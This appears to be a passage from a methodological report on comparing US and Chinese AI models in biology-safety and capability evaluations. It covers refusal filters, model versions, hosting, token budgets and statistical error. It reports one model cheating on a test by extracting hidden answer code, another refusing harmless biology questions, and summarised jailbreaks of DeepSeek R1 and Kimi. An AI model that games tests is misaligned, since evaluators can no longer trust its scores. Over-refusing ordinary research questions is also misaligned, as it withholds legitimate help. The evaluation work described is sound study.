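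SaferAI's result also provides little evidence about whether Z.ai has a biology filter, because a filter that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would have let the LAB-Bench questions through. To find out, someone would have to send CAISI's or BioTIER's questions through Z.ai's API and compare the refusals with those from the downloaded weights.

### The dispute over which product to test

One argument for testing the weights is that the result should hold for as long as people use them, since Z.ai can't change or withdraw copies people already have. Results for hosted US models go out of date faster. Between May and July, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 on BioTIER's hazardous prompts fell from 34 points to 19. CAISI's comparison with US models is similarly specific to the summer of 2026.

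There are also good reasons to test the hosted service. According to Willison, GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and its weights take up 1.51 terabytes, so almost nobody can run the full model at home. Most people will use it through Z.ai or another host. They probably include many of the novices whom developers worry about most, since someone who needs help with basic laboratory work may not know how to set up a model on rented servers either. Testing the API would also show how Z.ai protects its own service.

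CAISI's test doesn't quite match the most capable attacker either, because it left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and someone who can run the weights may also be able to remove them. CAISI acknowledges this and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The refusal rate hardly matters for an attacker who can remove the refusals, so it is more useful to measure the model's knowledge in that case.

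A third and possibly large group, the customers of hosting companies that add no filter, would encounter something closer to the configuration CAISI tested. They get GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals but no other safeguards, and they need no special skill or equipment.

Different decisions therefore call for different comparisons. Someone judging how Z.ai trains its models should compare GLM-5.2's weights with US models with their filters off. Someone judging how well the companies protect their own services should test GLM-5.2 and the US models through their public APIs. A government assessing how much releasing the weights adds to what the public can already get would want something close to CAISI's comparison and a test of whether the answers are right.

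### Tests of newer Chinese models

Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, and CAISI published an assessment of it on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says that the assessment covered hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July also focused on hacking. Neither assessment provides a biology refusal rate to compare with GLM-5.2's. It is unsafe to assume that GLM-5.3 behaves like GLM-5.2, because Z.ai may have changed the training.

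Evidence on biology since August is more limited. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026) reported that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Moonshot's model.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small, informal test of whether models refuse ordinary research questions. A molecular biologist wrote one harmless question about preparing clinical samples and graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 each got 85% at their highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 got 75%, as did Kimi K3 at a lower reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question and one grader can't establish which model is best at biology.

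SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 also refused many harmless prompts. It answered only 37.3% of them on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, after its filter changed. It refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts both times, so it would have looked almost perfect in both weeks on a test made up only of sensitive questions, like CAISI's. Such a test can't measure how often a model refuses legitimate biology questions, which is one of the main drawbacks of a strict filter and one reason researchers might choose a Chinese open-weight model instead.

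SecureBio now repeats BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers and publishes the results on its dashboard. In the first month, from early October to early November, it highlighted changes in Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 and described most other models as steady. Repeated tests of open-weight models would be easier to interpret if SecureBio also tested a saved copy of the weights, because any change that appeared only in the hosted version would have to come from the host.

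## Which version of a model was tested

Saving a copy of the weights also shows which system a tester scored, which a model's name often doesn't. "DeepSeek R1", "GPT-5.6 Sol" and "Claude Opus 5.5" can each refer to several systems with different training, sizes or filters, so readers who match scores by name may compare the wrong ones.

### The DeepSeek remark of February 2025

One of the best-known assessments of a Chinese model on biology didn't specify the version tested or include any figures. Schneider (2025) interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a *ChinaTalk* episode dated 5 February. Amodei described tests of whether models could produce information about bioweapons that a web search or a textbook wouldn't readily supply. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against giving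 such information.

Amodei called DeepSeek "worst" for its lack of refusals, not for knowing more about bioweapons than other models. He added that current models probably weren't "literally dangerous in this way".

Anthropic supplied more detail over the next seven months. In a letter to the White House science office on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January, had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even openly malicious ones. R1 is probably the model Amodei meant, though the letter's "most" is a weaker claim than his "no blocks whatsoever".

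The first figures came in September and were for a different release. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), Anthropic's written answers to Congress, reports that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update, refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The gap is probably too large to be chance, even with only 24 questions. But the Claude models didn't refuse about half the questions, although the member of Congress whom Anthropic was answering had said that Claude consistently refused such requests. Clark gave no count for the original R1, so the 4 of 24 can't serve as the missing figure behind Amodei's remark.

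### How Cisco's test became Anthropic's

Cisco had released its own test of R1 on the Friday before the interview, according to Fortune (2025). Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, ran an automatic jailbreaking program on 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. The program got R1 to comply with all 50.

News coverage mentioned both tests, and some readers confused them. In one online discussion, a commenter attributed Cisco's 100% figure to Anthropic. Another pointed out that the number came from Cisco and wasn't specific to bioweapons.

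HarmBench's seven categories include chemical weapons, as SecurityWeek reported, but also cybercrime, misinformation, copyright violations and harassment. Cisco's sample covered six categories, with about eight prompts in each if they were evenly spread. The commenter who corrected the mistake added that R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had all done equally badly on the chemical and biological prompts. Cisco's test is therefore poor evidence that R1 had weaker biology safeguards than those two US models. The overall gap between R1 and Llama, 100% against 96%, was only two prompts.

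The US models' names got mixed up as well. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave an 86% attack success rate for "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. Cisco had tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the 86% rate was for GPT-4o.

Cisco's post doesn't specify which size of R1 the company tested. The post describes a large model with 671 billion parameters and smaller ones with 1.5 to 70 billion. A reader asked about the tested model's size in a comment below the post, but no reply appears.

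### Several models in one family

DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output. The small model may share the large one's name even though it is partly another company's work. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, has DeepSeek R1 in its subtitle, but its experiments with further training used R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. It used the full R1, which is almost ten times as large, only in the jailbreak tests. If the distilled model refuses a biology question, the reason may lie in Meta's training as much as in DeepSeek's.

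Some developers also offer a faster, cheaper model alongside the main one. Ahamed, Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4-flash with 40 biology prompts, while CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with V4 Pro. CAISI writes "DeepSeek V4 Pro" in its table of capability scores but only "DeepSeek V4" in its description of the safeguard tests, where it probably also means Pro. If so, listing CAISI's refusal results with those of Ahamed and colleagues under "DeepSeek V4" would combine results from two different models.

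An updated model often has the same name as the original except for a date at the end, which people tend to drop. An update can change some abilities but not others. According to Clark, R1-0528 was better than the original R1 at cybersecurity but about the same on biodefense tests.

| Short name | Releases that testers have used |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | R1, R1-0528, R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| DeepSeek V4 | V4 Pro, V4-Pro-0813, V4-flash |
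| Kimi K2 | K2 0905 Instruct, K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 |
| Qwen3 | 235B Instruct 2507, 235B Thinking, Qwen3-Coder |

The two Qwen3 235B models are the same size, but only one is built to reason before it answers. A score labeled just "Qwen3 235B" could come from either.

### Pre-release versions

US developers and their invited testers often score a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training has finished. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 scores came from a checkpoint. The final model can do better or worse than the checkpoint did.

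In 2024, OpenAI published scores for both a "near-final" version of o1-preview and the final model on one biology test, ProtocolQA. The near-final version scored 74.5% and the final model scored 81%. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79%, so only the final model beat them. If OpenAI used the same 108 questions that it later adapted for an open-ended version of the test, the difference is about seven questions, which could be partly luck. The blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out that most of the biology scores in the o1-preview system card came from the near-final version. For a harder test of tacit laboratory knowledge, OpenAI gave only that version's score, 69.1%.

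SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol during its assessment. To keep the report simple, it published results for one described to it as the representative launch candidate and for a version of that checkpoint without guardrails. An outside tester has to trust such a description because it can't compare the checkpoint's weights with those of the model the developer eventually releases.

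A developer may also change a model because of what the tester found, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A score for the version that SecureBio tested first would apply to a model that the public never received.

Outsiders usually test Chinese open-weight models after release, so in a US-China comparison the uncertainty about checkpoints mostly affects the US score.

### Two releases called GPT-5.6 Sol

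On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT and left the earlier version running in Codex and ChatGPT Work. Both versions have the same name, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) labels them "July" and "August".

The two releases differ slightly in how they handle hazardous biology. With OpenAI's filters left out of the test, the July version gave unsafe answers to 8.9% of dual-use prompts and the August version to 5.5%. For the most severe prompts, the rates were 5.7% and 4.6%. OpenAI describes the August version as on par with the July one but doesn't give the number of prompts. Chance could easily produce the gap on dual-use prompts if there were 200 of them, but would be unlikely to if there were 2,000.

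SecureBio's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol are from before August, so they don't cover the version ChatGPT users got when they chose that model on 7 August. Some of OpenAI's own results also cover only one release. OpenAI skipped a protein-design test for the August version because results on two related tests were already below their danger thresholds, and it referred readers to the July version's score.

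In the same system card, OpenAI takes its comparison figures for older models from their latest versions, and warns that these figures may differ from those it published at launch. Two OpenAI documents can therefore give different scores for "GPT-5.5" without either being wrong.

Anthropic had reused the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same way in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI had to write "the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and add the release date, 22 October, to distinguish it from the original. Three months later, Cisco compared R1 with a group of models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SecurityWeek listed those models but didn't specify which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Cisco used.

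### One model called Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations it has vetted, because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. A large gap between their biology scores would mainly be due to Fable's filters.

The biology filter isn't necessarily off in a Mythos model, either. When the first pair came out in June 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as Fable 5 "with the safeguards lifted in some areas" and offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Cyberdefenders have little need for unfiltered answers about virology, so a tester with a Mythos account would have to ask which filters Anthropic had removed for that account.

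Approved customers can also use a model with fewer restrictions under the same name. Anthropic says security teams can apply to use more of the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Two customers could therefore send the same request to Claude Opus 5.5 and get different results because only one had been approved.

Some answers under the name Fable 5 came from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this handoff covered certain chemistry requests as well as biology. Anthropic said the handoff affected under 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers all uses of Fable. In a test made up of biology questions, the share could be close to 100%, judging by how many such questions Fable refused in Vals AI's tests.

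### Compressed copies

Hosts can store an open-weight model's weights at different levels of precision under the same release name. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 256, so quantization rounds the weights and can change the model's answers. Hosts accept this because it saves a lot of memory. At 8 bits, GLM-5.2 takes up about half of its original 1.5 terabytes.

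CAISI's compressed copy of GLM-5.2 used FP8, an 8-bit format. A public listing suggested that Z.ai used the same format. CAISI checked for configuration errors and damage from the compression by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test.

The check is good evidence against a serious fault, such as a wrongly loaded model, but it is less informative about small losses. CAISI's standard error on GPQA Diamond was two percentage points, so it could have missed a drop of two or three points. Because both tests measure ability, they can't show whether rounding the weights made GLM-5.2 slightly more or less likely to refuse a biology question. CAISI could have checked this by running its safeguard test on the 16-bit version too.

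### The same weights on different hosts

Scores can differ far more between hosting companies than CAISI's check would have allowed. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. The models included Z.ai's GLM-4.6, two versions of Kimi K2, Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, and each scored differently depending on the host. The widest spread The Decoder described was for GLM-4.6, whose accuracy ranged from around 80% to below 40% across 15 hosts.

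Most of the problems Epoch AI identified had little to do with the weights. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut answers off before the maximum length they advertised. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, so a model that would have scored 80% could score 40% if its host lost half of the replies. For its regular results, Epoch AI normally repeats a test until the errors are gone. Testers have to decide how to score failed requests, just as they do with refusals, and an empty reply can be either one.

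How a tester connects to a host also affects the results. Fireworks was one of the best hosts for GLM-4.6 when Epoch AI used its API directly, but it was among those that returned errors and cut-off answers through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosts. Amazon's hosting service didn't receive the reasoning setting that OpenRouter was supposed to pass on, so gpt-oss 120B performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

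*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, found surprising differences between hosts in gpt-oss 120B's scores on a mathematics test. The company averaged 32 runs for each host, so the differences are unlikely to be mostly chance.

Neither experiment used hazardous biology questions, but the same faults would lower a VCT or WMDP score, and they would often affect Chinese models more than US ones. Testers usually reach a closed US model through its developer or a major cloud company, whereas dozens of companies may host a Chinese open-weight model. Epoch AI found that hosts served the newest models worst, and testers most want results when a model is new. It also noted that testers with private questions may avoid a developer's own API because its data protection is often weaker. A biology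 tester who used another host instead in the week after a Chinese release could easily underestimate the model.

In a safeguard test, the same faults could make a model look safer than it is, because a grader might count a failed request as a refusal. Testers can avoid most of these faults by running the weights themselves, as CAISI did, or by first reproducing a known score on the host they plan to use.

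### What identifies a tested system

Six details are usually enough to tell whether two results are about the same system. The table applies them to three results discussed above.

| Detail | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | OpenAI's biology refusal scores for GPT-5.6 Sol | Amodei on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact release | GLM-5.2 | July and August versions, listed separately | "The DeepSeek model" |
| Date | Report dated 8 July 2026 | System card dated 6 August 2026 | Before 5 February 2025 |
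| Weight file | Downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Not public | Not given |
| Precision | FP8 | Not given | Not given |
| Host | CAISI's own servers | OpenAI | Not given |
| Filters | None added; trained refusals left in place | Left out of the scores | Not given |

CAISI could make its entry more exact by publishing a hash of the weight files, a short code calculated from their contents. If Z.ai replaced the files under the same name, the new files' hash would not match the published one. Outsiders can't check the weights or precision of a closed model like GPT-5.6 Sol, so they need the developer to label each release and announce when a product switches to a different release.

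## Sampling settings, computing budgets and effort to draw out ability

Two testers can load the same weights at the same precision and still report different scores, because each also decides how long the model may reason, what instructions and tools it gets, and how many attempts count. These choices can change a score by more than the difference between two leading models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b scored 67.1% on GPQA Diamond at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.1% at its highest. That 13-point spread is about three times the gap that CAISI measured between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the same test.

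### Temperature and prompts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly it favors the likeliest candidate. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for candidate i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking that candidate is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

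Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks the right answer to a question 80% of the time and a particular wrong one 20% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it would pick the right answer 94% of the time, and at temperature 2, 67% of the time. Lowering the temperature only makes the model choose its preferred answer more often, so a model that preferred the wrong answer by the same margin would give it 94% of the time at temperature 0.5. Over a whole test these effects partly cancel out, and the more reliable effect of a low temperature is that repeated runs agree with one another, right or wrong.

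CAISI and Reflection AI both used the sampling settings each developer recommends. This avoids lowering a model's score by using a temperature its developer never intended, but it relies on the developer having chosen well.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the question. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, in that order, and gave no mathematical advice. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of these tests, a set of 30 competition problems, slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, which both scored 97.1%. A drop of that size would have left GLM-5.2 at roughly 89–94%, clearly behind both models.

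### Reasoning effort and output limits

Users of many models can choose how much the model reasons before answering. The table shows how this setting affected gpt-oss-120b on tests that OpenAI ran without tools.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
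| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 53.0% | 55.9% | 57.6% |

Extra reasoning helped most in mathematics, where a model can work toward an answer, and least on general knowledge and medical conversations. In biology tests, it probably helps more with working out why an experiment failed than with recalling an obscure fact, which mostly depends on whether the model ever learned it. More reasoning can also lower scores. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did worse at high effort than at medium on a customer-service test and on the harder part of HealthBench.

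Companies' labels for effort settings don't correspond to fixed amounts of work. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at "maximum thinking", and Reflection AI used each model's highest available setting. All three testers were trying to draw out the model's best performance, but one model's highest setting may produce several times as many tokens as another's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaces single scores with curves that show performance at different levels of effort, and also estimates cost and response time. Curves like these for two models would allow a much better comparison than single scores, because readers could compare the models at equal cost.

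Reflection AI limited each reply to 65,536 tokens and did not class a reply that ran out of space as a refusal, so a model cut off before it gave an answer would have been marked wrong. If a model hits the limit on 8% of questions and would have answered 60% of those correctly, it loses almost five percentage points. A model that reasons at length loses more than a concise one under the same limit.

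Longer answers can also gain points when a grader checks them against a list of things to mention. OpenAI corrects for this on its test for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, by subtracting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The correction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. The rubrics for SecureBio's World Class Biology also list things an answer must not contain, so padding should help less.

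### Several attempts at the same question

Testers can use repeated attempts in three ways. Averaging the attempts gives a steadier estimate of how often the model is right. Taking the most common answer, called consensus, produces a single answer that may be better than a typical attempt. Best-of-several scoring gives credit if any attempt succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a task and its k attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

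1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score 30% if its attempts were averaged, but 83% if a task counted as solved when any of five attempts succeeded. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its measure as the average success rate "given 5 attempts per task", which could mean either scoring method.

Best-of-several scoring suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell immediately whether an attempt worked. In biology, someone with five different answers to a laboratory question may need five experiments to find the right one, and a novice may be unable to run any of them properly. A best-of-five biology score would therefore greatly overstate what most users could get from the model.

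Consensus doesn't require anyone to recognize the right answer, but it seems to help little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement from it on a multiple-choice biology test. This may be because gains on questions the model usually gets right are offset by losses on questions it usually gets wrong. If the wrong attempts all agree, a majority vote of five attempts is right 68% of the time on a question where a single attempt is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time where a single attempt is right 40% of the time.

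### Tools and token budgets

Testing a model as an agent requires a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to tools and returns the results. The tester usually sets a budget for the whole task, and its size can greatly affect scores. When SaferAI raised the budget on a hacking test from 2 million to 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2's score rose from 36.6% to 76.2% and GPT-5.5's rose from 55.4% to 88.1%, so the gap narrowed from 18.8 to 11.9 points.

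GLM-5.2 with the larger budget scored 20.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 with the smaller one. A reader comparing scores from different reports could easily rank the two models wrongly.

The bigger token budget narrowed the gap in percentage points but raised GLM-5.2's failure rate relative to GPT-5.5's. With 2 million tokens, GLM-5.2 failed 1.4 times as often as GPT-5.5 (63.4% against 44.6%), and with 50 million it failed twice as often (23.8% against 11.9%). GPT-5.5 had less room to improve, which by itself would shrink a gap measured in points, so the narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that a bigger budget favors GLM-5.2.

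UK AISI found that token budgets made less difference to its estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, it matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models that performed about as well. The matches stayed the same when it allowed 50 million tokens per task and used a larger set of tasks. An estimated lag in months may therefore be more stable than the scores it is based on, as long as the tester changes the budget for every model.

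Token counts from different testers may not measure the same thing. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens on some software and hacking tests. It counts everything the model writes in full, new input at 23% and all input at 2%. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so total input piles up quickly. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens, read 1 million new ones and sent 18.5 million in total would use exactly 1 million weighted tokens:

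400,000 + 0.23 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 18,500,000 = 1,000,000

Runs with the same token budget can differ widely in cost. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token hacking run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. Equal token budgets are reasonable for comparing how efficiently models work, but a fixed spending limit is closer to the choice a misuser faces.

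Tools can also let a model find the answers instead of working them out. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to a software task. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR thinks the harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Biology tests with web access carry a similar risk. Wallace and colleagues gave models a browser for ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, but blocked websites where the original versions might appear.

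### What is known about biology

CAISI's result with Z.ai's prompt was for mathematics and SaferAI's result with a larger budget was for hacking, so neither shows how much either change would affect a biology score. A hacking agent can make use of millions of extra tokens because it can try something, see it fail and try again, while a model answering a written virology question gets no such feedback.

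The closest equivalent in biology is a test in which Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write laboratory robot scripts for a routine DNA assembly. Whenever a script failed to load, an assistant gave the model the exact error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one try. All three experiments then worked, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. The model could have found the same errors with the simulator it had during those earlier tests, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it didn't always check its work thoroughly. A tester who scores the first script and one who passes back error messages would therefore report different levels of ability for the same model.

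The effect of tools on question-and-answer tests seems to vary. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in a version of gpt-oss specially trained for biology to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing. But SecureBio's main results give GPT-5.6 Sol about 68% on World Class Biology, in a chart that labels the model "Codex" after OpenAI's coding agent, and a separate note gives about the same score without the Codex harness. If the main result was obtained with the harness, the harness made almost no difference on that test.

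OpenAI plots GPT-5.6's biology scores against reasoning effort but states only the best scores in its text, such as 55.5% for Sol on 350 virology questions. In bede.im's informal test, Kimi K3 scored ten points higher at a higher reasoning setting, but the gain came from a single question. None of this evidence compares a Chinese model and a US model on the same biology test at two budgets. Any group that already has both models running could easily do this experiment.

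### What a margin of error covers

SecureBio doesn't say whether the margin of ± 0.3 points on GPT-5.5's VCT score of 52.0% is a standard error, a standard deviation or a 95% margin. Under any of these definitions, the figure is too small to include the uncertainty that comes from having chosen these 322 questions and not others. If p is the score and N is the number of questions, that uncertainty can reach:

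√(p × (1 − p) / N) = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 0.028

The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, about nine times the published margin. It would be slightly smaller if GPT-5.5 got a question right in some runs and wrong in others. But a variation of only 0.3 points means that it got mostly the same questions right each time, and the standard error stays between 2.6 and 2.8 points whichever definition of the margin SecureBio used. The ± 0.3 must therefore describe variation between runs.

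More runs would shrink the 0.3 but barely change the 2.8. The 0.3 is the right figure for predicting GPT-5.5's score if SecureBio ran the same test again. Treating the score as a measure of general skill at virology troubleshooting requires the 2.8, which gives a 95% range of about 46.5% to 57.5%. Even that range may be too narrow, because the same virologist often wrote several questions, and a model that is strong in one author's specialty may do well on all of that author's questions.

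The table compares published margins with the largest standard error that the choice of questions could produce.

| Result | Published margin | Questions | Largest standard error from the choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on VCT, 52.0% | ± 0.3 | 322 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 on MBCT, 56.2% | ± 0.5 | 200 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 on World Class Biology, 53.2% | ± 0.6 | 96 | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, 91.4% | ± 2.0 | 198 | 2.0 |

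The first three margins are from SecureBio and the last is from CAISI, which labels its margins as standard errors. CAISI's figure matches the formula, so it apparently accounts for the choice of questions. A reader comparing the two testers' results might conclude that SecureBio measures far more precisely, but their margins measure different things. Liu and colleagues use a third convention, a 95% interval, which is normally about twice as wide on each side as a standard error.

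### Two models on the same questions

The choice of questions matters less when two models take the same test. If the test happens to include many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. If the models took separate tests, each with a standard error of 2.8 points, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(2.8² + 2.8²) ≈ 4.0

On a shared test, only the questions where the models got different results affect the comparison. If a is the number that only the first model got right and b is the number that only the second got right, the standard error of the difference is:

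√(a + b − (a − b)² / N) / N

Suppose two hypothetical models, one US and one Chinese, take the 322 questions. They get the same 129 right and the same 133 wrong. The US model alone gets another 38 right, and the Chinese model alone gets another 22. The US model scores 51.9% and the Chinese model 46.9%, a gap of five points. The formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points, so the gap is just over two standard errors and probably isn't chance. If the same two scores had come from separate sets of questions, the gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

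This calculation needs each model's results on individual questions. SecureBio has these for every model it tests, but a reader who has only two published totals has to use the wider margin.

Very small gaps between models are unreliable even when both take the same test. Reflection AI measured 52% for its own Beam and 50.5% for Kimi K3 on 107 text-only virology questions, averaging three runs. The gap is less than two questions. Even if the models' results had differed on only ten questions, the standard error would be about three points, twice the gap.

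### Who gets help from the developer

US developers often advise outside testers on how to get the best results from their models. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for using GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex harness and access to the model's unedited reasoning. It also gave SecureBio suggestions for drawing out the model's full abilities, although SecureBio kept control of its methods. In its own biology tests, OpenAI tried several prompts and harnesses where relevant, but it still describes the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

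Outside testers usually rely on public instructions for a Chinese open-weight model. Some audits run it once at a host's default settings, as Agarwal did with Kimi K3. More careful testers include Reflection AI, which ran Chinese models three times at their highest reasoning setting, and CAISI, which followed Z.ai's recommendations, including the system prompt. But using recommended settings takes less effort than building a harness around a model or training a special version of it. UK AISI did neither for the open-weight models in its hacking tests, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

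A tester who wants to know what GPT-5.6 Sol can do should use the best harness available, so the advice isn't a reason to distrust the US scores. But it makes them hard to compare with scores from a tester who had no such help. SecureBio also published approximate scores without the Codex harness: 54% on VCT, 60% on MBCT and 68% on World Class Biology. These are better to compare with the scores of a Chinese model tested without a special harness. The 54% is close to the 55.5% that OpenAI measured on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, so OpenAI's extra effort seems to have added little on this kind of test.

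### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The clearest example of unequal effort is an August 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss, they wanted to know how dangerous an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make it, so they trained a version to draw out as much biological ability as they could. They then compared this version with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as well as with OpenAI's own o3.

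The team gave the models the same biology tests and tried to keep refusals from lowering the scores. But only gpt-oss received the special training, and the Chinese models did not get the same tools.

The specially trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It was comparable to Kimi K2 on a test of practical knowledge that is rarely written down and slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. On a set of long-form questions, the differences between it and all three Chinese models were within the noise. In SecureBio's tests it beat DeepSeek by about 3–5 points on average, even though DeepSeek had a browser in those tests. Special training for DeepSeek might have closed a gap of that size.

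The team acknowledged that it had underestimated the Chinese models' worst-case abilities. It expected most differences in setup to favor gpt-oss, so a Chinese model that still scored higher was probably more capable. A lead for gpt-oss, however, could have come from the training or the tools.

This bias was acceptable for OpenAI's purpose, which was to decide whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. Underestimating the Chinese models would make gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was, so the error favored caution. The same numbers would be misleading as a ranking of US and Chinese models, because the extra effort spent on the US model would look like greater ability.

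The same study allows a fairer comparison between the Chinese models and the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, which had roughly the same treatment. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of this ordinary version. But it did significantly better than its competitors on TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that weren't available online. That lead can't be due to the special training, although a single test isn't enough to rank the models overall.

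### When default settings are the right choice

Testers can defend using default settings on the grounds that most people never change them. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to its own safety tests. It tests for disallowed content and mental health at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because those settings account for the vast majority of use. It treats tests of ability separately.

Default settings are right for estimating how often ordinary customers of Moonshot or OpenAI receive hazardous answers, or for comparing the two products as customers normally use them. The results then partly reflect each company's decisions about cost and speed, since a company that chooses a low default reasoning setting to save money gives its users a weaker model. When SecureBio asks a developer for a version close to the public one, it wants the tools, reasoning settings and safeguards to match.

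Test results at default settings are a poor guide to what a determined person could do with a model. They can also understate what a novice could do, because turning up the reasoning setting in an app may take one click. Writing a better harness takes skill, and training a special version of the model also takes money and expertise, so a tester could reasonably leave both out of an estimate for novices but not for a well-funded group.

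Downloaded models may have no single set of default settings. One host may turn reasoning on while another leaves it off, as Agarwal's two configurations of Kimi K3 showed. To measure ordinary use of a Chinese open-weight model, a tester would first have to find out which hosts people use and what settings those hosts apply.

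## Placing models on one statistical scale

Testers seldom give the same questions to every model they want to compare, because new tests come out, old ones become too easy and some runs fail. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from school and aptitude testing, lets testers compare test-takers who answered partly different questions. CAISI uses it to produce overall scores for Chinese and US models, and SecureBio uses a closely related method for biology.

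### How the method works

The simplest version gives each model one number for ability, θ, and each question one number for difficulty, δ. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

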